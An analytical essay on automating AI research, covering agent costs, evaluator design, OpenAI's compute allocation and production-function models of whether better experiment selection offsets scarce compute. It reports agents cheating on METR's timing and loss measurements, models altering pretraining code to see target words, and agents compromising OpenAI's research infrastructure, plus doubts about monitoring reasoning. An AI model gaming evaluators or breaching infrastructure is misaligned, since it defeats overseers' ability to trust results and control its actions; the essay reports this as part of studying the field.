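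The comparison between people and automated systems also depends on the starting point. Before the speedrun's nineteenth record, people needed only about $200 of work for each 1% improvement, mostly because they were importing known techniques. The search in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* started from code at this easy stage. Its models may also have remembered speedrun records from training, since METR found that later Claude models could name specific ones. When METR started from the March 2026 record, no model showed any knowledge of later records.

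Newer agents have done better against people, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, though sometimes at great expense. Renting the chips for the 2% gain by Prime Intellect's agents would have cost about $96,000, compared with $5,000 of human work for a 2% gain at METR's rate. The comparison is very rough because one contest measures training steps and the other measures training time, but it suggests that agents can beat a human record and still be a more expensive way to make progress.

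### When the score stops being a good guide

Automated search works well when the evaluator takes little compute to run and a higher score really means a better result. Researchers choose such problems partly because their systems can handle them, so the published successes are not a representative sample of research. Novikov and colleagues explicitly exclude problems that need manual experiments. METR warns that the features that make the speedrun easy to study could make agents look more useful than they would be in AI research generally.

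An agent can also raise a score without solving the problem. In early versions of METR's test, agents tried to cheat on the timing and on the measured loss, so METR put the clock, the validation data and the loss calculation outside the agent's control. During the development of the execution-grounded search, models repeatedly changed the pretraining code in ways that let the model being trained see the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then made the final test reveal only one word at a time. Finding and closing such loopholes adds to the work of building an evaluator.

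Even a valid score becomes less informative after a search has used it many times. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on improving how models learn mathematics and programming, for example by choosing training data or designing rewards. The agents saw results on one set of problems, while the researchers kept other tests hidden. The final strategies usually beat simple alternatives on the hidden tests too, but later gains on the visible problems did not always carry over.

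One reward design raised the share of visible problems that the model solved in at least one of several tries from 49.0% to 52.4%. On a hidden test of similar mathematics problems, the share fell from 46.8% to 42.0%, although it rose on two harder tests. A lab can guard against gains that don't carry over by reserving some tests for the end, but those tests become less independent each time the lab uses them to choose a winner.

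Free-standing projects often have no reliable score. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that ran hundreds of experiments on AI-written ideas about agents and virtual environments, and reported 19 discoveries. After outside review, code checks and attempts to repeat the results, only six proved both minimally sound and at least slightly new. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so it cannot guide thousands of attempts as an automatic score can.

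Weng and colleagues consider DeepScientist's approach impractical for pretraining large models, because too few of its ideas succeed to justify the cost of each test. METR notes that the true effect of a new pretraining method may become clear only after millions of dollars of training. Small runs cost less, but testing more ideas with them raises the chance of finding a change that helps only at small scale.

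Much useful work is still possible within these limits. METR expects that some improvements to frontier models, including better post-training and faster inference, will take little compute to check. AlphaEvolve's results at Google are of this kind. They are good evidence that automated search can make a lab's existing computations more efficient, but weak evidence that it can choose a new research direction that needs a lot of compute to test.

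### Mathematics needs almost no experiments

Solutions to some mathematical problems take very little compute to check. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems that require constructing an object with particular properties. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. In one case, it placed 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Although such an arrangement is hard to find, checking it only requires calculating the distances between spheres.

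AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had relied on for 56 years. Here too, a short exact calculation shows whether the answer is right, so clever wording and statistical noise can't affect the result.

Similarly, verifying a formal proof written in a language that a computer can check takes very little compute compared with training a model. A system can therefore test every proof it writes, and most of the compute goes to the inference needed to write them. AlphaEvolve's searches for mathematical objects also used some compute to run the programs it wrote, each of which typically had a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, to look for a better answer.

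Rapid progress in mathematics is good evidence that models can produce valuable ideas, but little evidence of how many GPU-hours they would need to improve a large model. Rejecting a wrong proof takes almost no compute, while a lab may need a large training run to discover that a promising idea about pretraining is wrong.

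## How do AI labs decide which experiments to run?

An automated search tests ideas for a task that people have already chosen. Before that, a large AI lab has to decide how to divide its chips among hundreds of projects. Companies rarely disclose how they do this, but investor documents and OpenAI's own descriptions give a partial picture.

### Where the compute goes

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) covers OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It estimates how much of the money each company spent on research and development (R&D) compute went to final training runs, the ones that directly produced released models.

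| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% (about $480 million) |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% (about $32 million) |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% (about $27 million) |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total rests on documents that it shared with investors in September 2024, which included projections for the end of that year. Denain and Wu matched each total with the models the company released about a quarter later, since a company pays for training some months before a release. For most models, they estimated the cost of the final run as:

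cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁴ operations on H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the run would take 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.2 million. But Denain and Wu considered 15% to 35% utilisation plausible for initial training, and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

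The OpenAI estimate depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which would cost $130 million to $1.2 billion at the same range of prices. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, so final runs almost certainly took a minority of it, though the exact share is uncertain. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, confirmed the general pattern in the Core Memory podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), saying that more compute goes into exploration than into training the final model.

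The other 90% of OpenAI's R&D spending covered experiments, but also generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never released. Experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The OpenAI figures predate the heavy use of coding agents, so the split may have changed since.

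### Why followers may need fewer experiments

A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders' results. If one idea in fifty works, the leader has to test about fifty to find it, while a follower that hears which one worked needs only enough runs to confirm it. Denain and Wu list several ways this knowledge spreads, including publications, rumours and training on a leading model's output. Even just knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide what to focus on.

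Followers should therefore spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, fits this prediction. Z.ai does not clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's.

MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That figure is too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the research behind them in the total. Three companies are too few, and the estimates too uncertain, to show whether followers need fewer experiments.

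The final run of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 took up to two-thirds of the project's total compute, a far larger share than at OpenAI. The team was building a small model in a field where others had already published many of the methods. However, the SmolLM3 figure covers one project, while the company-wide figures include research that never led to a release.

### Ranking 300 projects

Every one to two months, Chen and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, review a spreadsheet of about 300 projects. Chen told Core Memory that they try to understand each project as well as they can and then rank them all. The research organisation had about 500 people at the time of the interview in late 2025. Chen wants them to know the main priorities, which he communicates partly through how he allocates compute.

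Chen and Pachocki could not review a large pool of AI proposals this way. If they each spent 20 minutes per project, reviewing all 300 projects would take each of them 100 hours, and reviewing 3,000 proposals would take 1,000. Someone else, or a model, would have to narrow the pool first, and the leaders could choose only from the proposals that remained. Researchers presumably make most decisions about single experiments within the 300 projects, where they can test an agent's suggestion without asking the chief scientist.

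Chen did not explain whether the ranking uses each project's total value or its value per GPU-hour. Either way, the cutoff where the chips run out implies a marginal value of compute.

Chen said the hardest decision is telling people that OpenAI can't fund their project for now. He puts a core roadmap ahead of other work. For example, OpenAI focused on pretraining for about six months before the interview, and Chen credited that effort with making its models competitive with Google's Gemini 3.

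The roadmap can include unpopular ideas. More than two years before the interview, OpenAI invested in models that reason at length before answering, although its existing training methods were still working well and many people saw little need for another. Reasoning models later became standard across the industry. Researchers might have rejected the project if they had voted on it, so the example supports giving leaders some freedom to pursue ideas that seem unlikely to work. But Chen was describing a project that succeeded, and a fair assessment would also have to include unpopular projects that used a lot of compute and failed.

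Similarly, he said that some of OpenAI's best researchers produce huge numbers of ideas, many of them bad, and then have an exceptional one just as their manager begins to doubt them. The best-of-N formula implies that this variation in quality is valuable if the lab can recognise the exceptional idea.

### Backroom deals

People at OpenAI find creative ways to make "backroom deals" for GPUs, Chen said. If one team has chips it doesn't need this week and another has an urgent experiment, a private trade uses the chips better than following a month-old ranking would. But deals could also make the allocation worse if a team gets more compute because its leader is persuasive or well connected.

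The interviewer pointed out that everyone comes to argue for a project they have worked on for weeks or months and believe is the most important. Chen agreed that the process is difficult and said he responds by stating the priorities clearly. This helps people predict which projects will get compute, but it doesn't correct for overconfident advocates.

A lab could compare each team's predictions with its results and discount the forecasts of teams that usually promise too much.

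Chen runs the process he described, so his account is better evidence of how OpenAI intends to allocate compute than of how well it does so. The cost-benefit test that Ted Moskovitz described at Anthropic applies later, to results that might go into a large training run.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted some experiments

In August 2026, OpenAI had to move GPUs between projects at short notice. Early evidence suggested that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, so on August 7 the company required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the next week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, that increase offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of these GPUs, and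 that total use fell by about 2%.

Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if additional compute was valuable. We can't tell from this how valuable it was, because the replacements could have been almost as useful as the Astra experiments or barely worth running. OpenAI considers the pattern consistent with researchers switching projects, and has heard from staff who did.

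A few weeks earlier, the main limit had been security rather than chips. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Compute use for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new restrictions, and even projects with a high value per GPU-hour couldn't run without a safe environment.

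Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes Pachocki's prediction that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress. Monitoring means checking what models are doing, partly by reading their written reasoning, which Pachocki thinks is becoming less reliable as evidence. If he is right, labs choosing an experiment will have to consider how safely they can run it, as well as its value and the compute it needs.

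### What researchers delegate to agents

OpenAI's researchers began using agents heavily only in 2026. A chart that the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog shows the median researcher's daily use rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. OpenAI put the 90th percentile at more than $7,000 a day, over ten times the median, and by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). All these figures value tokens at OpenAI's customer prices.

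In November, OpenAI published *The jagged frontier*, its second report on how agents affect its research. Agents now complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Their performance depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that they succeed 79% of the time at checking training runs but fail 75% of the time at complex coding related to inference.

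Agents are especially useful for supervising experiments that are already running. This lets each researcher run more experiments at once, which increases demand for chips, but it does little to help researchers choose better experiments.

Success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths, but longer tasks still often needed human help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

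These success rates are hard to compare over time because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the rate could stay flat despite real progress. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. A task counts as a success if the agent did what the researcher asked, even if the experiment wasn't worth running.

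The tiny share of high-level planning in agents' output is weak evidence that people still choose the research direction, because a decision takes few words. An agent might write 50,000 tokens of code and then one sentence recommending that the team drop an experiment. Almost none of that output is planning, yet the sentence may matter more than the code. The company's direct statement that people judge which ideas and results to pursue is better evidence, though those people may be relying on analyses that agents wrote.

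The division of work may also change soon. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn explains that such a system would be able to set its own research questions, so choosing experiments would become part of its job.

### Why the rise in experiments is hard to interpret

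OpenAI's record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, as well as with growth in its compute. The two explanations are hard to separate because:

experiments per person = GPU-hours per person ÷ GPU-hours per experiment

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 GPU-hours a month and runs 20 experiments of 50 hours each. If the lab doubles the researcher's compute, the researcher can run 40 without any help from agents. If compute stays the same but an agent makes it easy to launch ten-hour experiments instead, the number rises to 100. OpenAI did not publish compute per person or the average size of an experiment, so outsiders can't tell which of these changes occurred.

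More compute and better agents could both have been necessary, because a researcher who previously had time to set up only 20 experiments might have left the extra 1,000 hours of compute unused. To separate their effects, OpenAI could compare researchers who had similar amounts of compute but started using agents at different times. It would also have to check that the early adopters weren't already its most productive experimenters.

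A lab also needs to know what share of its experiments led to an improvement. OpenAI's September report doesn't give that figure or separate the experiments agents proposed from those people proposed, so it can't show whether an AI's idea deserves compute ahead of a person's. Attribution would be difficult anyway. If a researcher asks an agent for ten variations on a method, rejects nine and rewrites the last, both have contributed to the proposal. A lab could still record who suggested the original idea and who chose it.

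### Agents and experiments compete for chips

A lab could run experiments on many of the chips that its agents use for inference. At the November price of an H100, $7,000 would rent about 100 of them for a day, or 2,400 GPU-hours. OpenAI's own cost is lower because customer prices include a margin. If that margin were 50%, which Epoch AI considered plausible for OpenAI's inference in 2024, one researcher at the 90th percentile would be using the equivalent of about 50 H100s for agents alone.

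Across the whole research organisation, this was still fairly small in August. At least a tenth of researchers used $7,000 or more a day and the next four-tenths used $600 or more, so the average was at least $940 a day. For 500 people working 250 days a year, that comes to about $120 million at customer prices, or 2.4% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The true average could be much higher, since this calculation counts every heavy user at $7,000 and the less active half at nothing.

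Such a small share could grow quickly. If it doubled every month, the rate Epoch AI reported, $120 million a year would become almost $4 billion a year in five months. OpenAI couldn't sustain that growth for long without getting many more chips or diverting them from experiments and customers.

To judge whether agents are worth the compute they use, a lab can consider what the same chips would achieve in experiments. Suppose a team has 1,000 equally valuable GPU-hours and gives 100 of them to agents that help choose and set up experiments. The remaining 900 hours then have to produce at least 11% more per hour to make up for the loss. An agent could easily achieve that by catching a bug before a long run.

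## Can better choice of experiments make up for a shortage of compute?

A lab that moves chips from experiments to agents is betting that extra thinking can replace some testing. Economists study such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The usual one in this debate is:

output = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour (from people or AI agents), and output is the pace of research progress. The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips can keep speeding up by adding labour. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed stock of chips limits the pace of progress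 however much labour the lab adds. If σ is exactly 1, there is no such limit, but doubling labour alone always less than doubles the pace.

### A ceiling on what labour can add

Suppose a is 0.5, ρ is −0.4 (an elasticity of about 0.71) and both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. As labour grows, L^(−0.4) shrinks towards zero and output approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. A lab with unlimited researchers and no new chips could therefore make progress at most about 5.7 times as fast as before.

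Suppose better triage doubles what the lab gets from each GPU-hour. The ceiling stays at 5.7 if this works like a doubling of labour, but rises to 11.3 if it works like a doubling of compute.

| Labour | Output without better triage | Triage counted as twice the labour | Triage counted as twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 2.93 | 3.94 |
| 100 | 3.92 | 4.26 | 7.04 |
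| 1,000 | 4.85 | 5.03 | 9.26 |
| Unlimited | 5.66 | 5.66 | 11.31 |

At the start, it makes no difference whether triage counts as labour or as compute. Once agents have multiplied labour a thousandfold, triage adds 4% to output if it counts as labour and 91% if it counts as compute.

Choosing experiments takes labour, but it reduces wasted GPU-hours, so its effect should be counted mainly as a gain in compute. The agent that Foster and colleagues tested needed 14.9 hours of GPU time to reach a score that random choice reached in 24, so each of its hours was equivalent to about 1.6 hours of random choice. If that gain held for a whole lab, it would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to about 9.

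Triage has a limit, because a lab still has to run each successful idea at least once. In DeepScientist's search, 1.9% of tests succeeded. If every test needs the same compute, running only the successful ones would multiply successes per GPU-hour by about 53. A lab whose experiments already succeed half the time could at most double what it gets from its compute, unless some successes are worth much more than others.

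Extra labour also has diminishing returns for selection, as the best-of-N formula implies. Agents that wrote and read a thousand times as many proposals would raise the ceiling only a little, unless research produces rare, very large successes.

Even without a ceiling, the effect of triage depends on whether it raises the yield of compute or of labour. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put compute's share of a leading lab's research spending at about two-thirds. With that share and an elasticity of substitution of 1, output is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is compute and L is labour. Doubling the yield of compute then speeds up progress by 59%, the same effect as quadrupling labour.

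### Two answers from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that every lab chose the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wanted to do, which implies:

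ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute and labs respond by doubling compute per employee, σ is 1. If they instead raise compute per employee sixfold, σ is about 2.6.

This first model gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data.

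Their second model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute needed to train its largest AI models. They reason that bigger AI models need bigger experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

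The same history supports opposite answers about whether compute can substitute for researchers, depending on whether we price a unit of compute or a near-frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as happens when one input can substitute for another. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Labs still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they could not easily do without them.

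Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and with a different way of calculating compute prices. The table gives the larger of the two standard errors in brackets.

| Data | Compute model | Near-frontier experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
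| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

They describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which makes the inputs complements rather than substitutes. In practice it differs little from 1, since with equal weights it would put the ceiling above 300. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out complements.

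The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the fact that the model accounts for 98% of the variation is little evidence that it is right.

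The ratio of research compute to training compute is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. That would make research compute about nine times training compute, not a third of it. Such an error would bias the estimates only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

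The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. With only four companies, even the standard errors are unreliable. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the first model should not have changed the answer if that model were correct, so the change favours the second model. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so the answer could have changed even if the first model were correct.

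Better algorithms also complicate the first estimate. If an experiment needs fewer operations each year, its price has fallen faster than the price of raw compute, and labs have run more experiments than you would expect from their compute alone. Adding the same growth to both the fall in price and the rise in the number of experiments pulls an estimate of 2.58 towards 1, though not below it.

Most importantly for triage, the study counts employees and treats them all as equally able, so it can't show what happens when the same number of researchers choose better experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. The model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves out experiment compute.

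### Is a laboratory like a factory?

Because there is no reliable estimate for AI research, some writers have borrowed one from other parts of the economy. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which gives the ρ of −0.4 used in the worked case. It argues that research needs data from experiments as well as thought, and that complementarity this strong would stop an acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold.

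Epoch AI offers two pieces of evidence from research itself. First, among areas of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Second, decades of automating researchers' programming, first with code libraries and lately with language models, have brought only marginal gains. Epoch AI calls all this evidence low-quality and accepts that AI research could be an exception.

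The matching growth rates are hard to interpret. An earlier Epoch AI article, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, suggests that they match because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. But growing investment could also have paid for more chips and more researchers at the same time.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson argues that estimates from other industries are a poor guide. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers become smarter or faster. The estimates tend to be lower over short periods than over long ones, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise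 around a new mix of inputs, which fast AI researchers might do in days or weeks.

The note's argument most relevant to triage is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. A washing machine factory can't learn much by making tiny washing machines, but an AI lab can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failures early. When its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that labs could use approaches that rely less on compute, and that some algorithmic progress needs no experiments.

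Forethought also finds the implied ceilings implausibly low. Estimates of ρ from other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. The note cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best. That improvement alone would exceed the 5.7 ceiling, but only eight people were asked, and nobody has tested their guesses.

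The best reply is that a lab may not be able to answer questions about large models with small experiments. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that most of the important software innovations seem to need a lot of compute to discover and to work only at large scale. If so, a lab can't make up for a shortage of compute by running many small experiments, however well it chooses them. Gundlach and colleagues' results on Transformers partly support this, though in their example a lab would still have picked the right design from small runs.

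Forethought answers that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though near-frontier experiments became scarcer because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. But this evidence is weakened by the growth in research labour over the same period. More labour can partly make up for fewer experiments, even if the two are complements. With ρ at −0.4, a lab with half as many experiments and ten times as much labour would still make progress 1.5 times as fast.

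Part of the disagreement comes from how each side counts the benefits of better selection. Someone could accept a ρ of −0.4 and also believe that better design, early stopping and better selection will make each GPU-hour five times as productive. The ceiling on the speed-up would be 28, close to the 32 implied by a ρ of −0.2 with no such gain. Both views would predict a large but limited speed-up. Their predictions would differ substantially only if labour could keep raising compute's productivity indefinitely, which would remove the fixed ceiling.

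### What the growth of compute implies

Another objection to the factory estimate comes from the history of AI. The production function treats compute and researchers symmetrically, so with ρ at −0.4, unlimited compute and a fixed research staff would also raise output at most 5.7-fold. Labs have added compute much faster than people, so if the estimate applied to AI research, they should by now have more chips than their researchers can use well.

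At the lower of Epoch's growth rates, experiment compute grows about 59,000-fold in a decade. If research labour grew 60-fold in that time, compute per researcher would rise about a thousandfold. If compute and labour started with equal weights, a lab that minimised its costs would then spend only 6% of its research budget on compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate the actual share at 59% to 75%, and researchers still ask for more chips.

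This is a strong argument against using ρ = −0.4 with raw compute as the input. But it isn't independent of Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, because both rely on the fact that labs kept spending heavily on compute as it became cheaper. Both also have the same weakness. If the true input is near-frontier experiments, that input has hardly grown, and labs have had to buy far more compute just to keep up with the size of their own models. In that case, a high share of spending would go to compute if the inputs were complements.

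A thought experiment counts against that version too. A lab with OpenAI's chips but researchers who thought ten times more slowly would surely make much slower progress, so it would be a strange coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping at exactly the speed of today's researchers.

The production function doesn't require such a coincidence, though, because the gains from faster researchers shrink gradually. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, making researchers ten times slower would slow progress by a factor of 4.1, and making them ten times faster would speed it up by a factor of 2.4. The assumption that the inputs have equal weight today is more questionable. High salaries for researchers and continued demand for chips suggest that both are still valuable, but not that they are equally valuable.

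### Taste that wears out

So far, the gain from triage has been a fixed multiplier on compute. Research taste works this way at any one moment. A lab can double its number of useful experiments either by doubling its compute and running twice as many, or by doubling its taste so that twice as many of the experiments it runs are useful.

But researchers acquire taste largely by seeing how experiments turn out, and some of what they learn goes out of date as models and methods change. A simple formula shows the consequence:

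long-run stock of taste = (experiments per month × lessons per experiment) ÷ share of lessons that expire each month

A lab that runs 100 experiments a month, learns one lesson from each and loses 10% of its lessons every month will level off at 1,000 useful lessons. Once the lab has drawn every lesson it can from its records, adding more agents to read them won't raise that number. An agent that learns twice as much from each experiment would double it, and so would running twice as many experiments. The lab therefore needs compute both to run experiments and to maintain its skill at choosing them. On this view, a lab short of compute will also find it hard to improve that skill.

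The strongest argument that better choices can make up for scarce compute is that AI systems may learn from experiments far more efficiently than people do. A lab could train a model to predict the results of all its past experiments, which are more than any researcher could study, and then skip any new ones whose results the model can predict confidently.

There is some evidence that much of this skill lasts. In Wang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 ranked untested changes fairly well without any of the lab's records, and Wen and colleagues' system did well on pairs of ideas newer than those it had trained on. But both studies mostly tested variations on familiar methods. The skill might become outdated much faster when the field moves to a new kind of training, as it did with reasoning models.

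### Measurements that would separate the views

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes an inexpensive survey asking managers at AI labs how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers could show which input is scarcer now but would reveal little about the elasticity. The next table shows how much faster progress would be with more labour and the same compute, starting from equal weights.

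| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10-fold | 2.45 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| 100-fold | 3.92 | 10.0 | 35.5 |

No manager could reliably tell a 38% gain from a 47% one. The predictions differ clearly only when labour grows at least tenfold, and no lab could add that many people quickly.

Agents make such changes practical. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Most estimates from other industries draw on far smaller shifts. The same paper suggests experiments that give teams random amounts of labour and compute, using AI instead of human labour to reduce the cost. Ho and Whitfill likewise propose giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

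A lab could combine the two by giving groups of agents the same research problem, with either a normal or a tenfold token budget and either a normal or a tenfold allowance of GPU-hours. If the elasticity is 0.71, the extra tokens should multiply progress by 2.4 for groups with the normal GPU allowance and by 4.1 for groups with the larger one. If it is 2.58, they should multiply progress by 4.6 with the normal allowance and by 2.2 with the larger one. However, ten times the tokens may not amount to ten times the labour if the agents keep proposing the same ideas.

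Such a test would cover only the scale at which the agents worked. Ho and Whitfill propose testing whether research needs near-frontier experiments by checking how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs carry over to large ones, but few organisations have enough compute for the large runs.

A lab could test the gain from selection separately by keeping the pool of proposals and the GPU budget fixed and varying only the effort that goes into choosing, from a quick reading by one model to a review using a hundred times as many tokens. If progress per GPU-hour kept rising with that effort, extra labour would act as extra compute and keep raising the ceiling on what a fixed GPU budget could achieve. If progress per GPU-hour soon levelled off, better selection would give a one-time gain but could not make up for a lasting shortage of chips.

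To measure how quickly research taste goes out of date, the lab could stop updating a model that predicts experimental results and test its accuracy on experiments from one, three and six months later. Comparing it with a second model that kept learning from new results would help separate any decline due to outdated knowledge from any due to later experiments being harder to predict.

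## What does this imply for the speed of AI progress?

Better selection of ideas can speed up AI progress without making it keep accelerating. Foster and colleagues' selection method took about 15 hours to reach a result that would otherwise take 24, which is like having 1.6 times the compute. A lab that adopts the method gets that gain once and needs a better method to speed up again.

In a feedback loop, each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner. The table compares three hypothetical futures for a lab that has a fixed stock of chips and takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms. In the first, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last because researchers find the easy ideas first. The second is the same, except that the lab also gets a one-off 1.6-fold speed-up. In the third, each generation of AI improves research enough that each doubling takes 20% less time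 than the last.

| Months needed for | No gain | One-off gain | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Second doubling | 14.4 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Fifth doubling | 24.9 | 15.6 | 4.9 |
| Tenth doubling | 61.9 | 38.7 | 1.6 |
| All ten | 311 | 195 | 54 |

The lab with the one-off gain stays ahead of the lab with the feedback loop for the first three doublings, so the size of a speed-up today doesn't show whether it is a one-off gain or the start of a feedback loop. To find out, a lab would have to check whether the speed-up keeps growing while its supply of chips stays the same.

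### The feedback condition

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the condition for a loop. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips do more research. Progress accelerates if software improves faster than the research effort needed to keep improving it. One can write this as a ratio:

r = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of total research effort so far

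If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency speeds up research by more than enough to offset the extra research the next doubling needs, so the doublings get shorter. Each one takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 0.71 times as long when r is 2 and 1.19 times as long when r is 0.8.

Forethought estimated how fast software improves from studies of how quickly the compute needed for a given result had fallen. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months for image recognition systems and about every 8 months for language models (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). The cost of running language models of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, though that figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settled on a doubling time of roughly six months for software efficiency. It concluded that efficiency had probably grown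 faster than research effort, which it measured by the number of people in the field.

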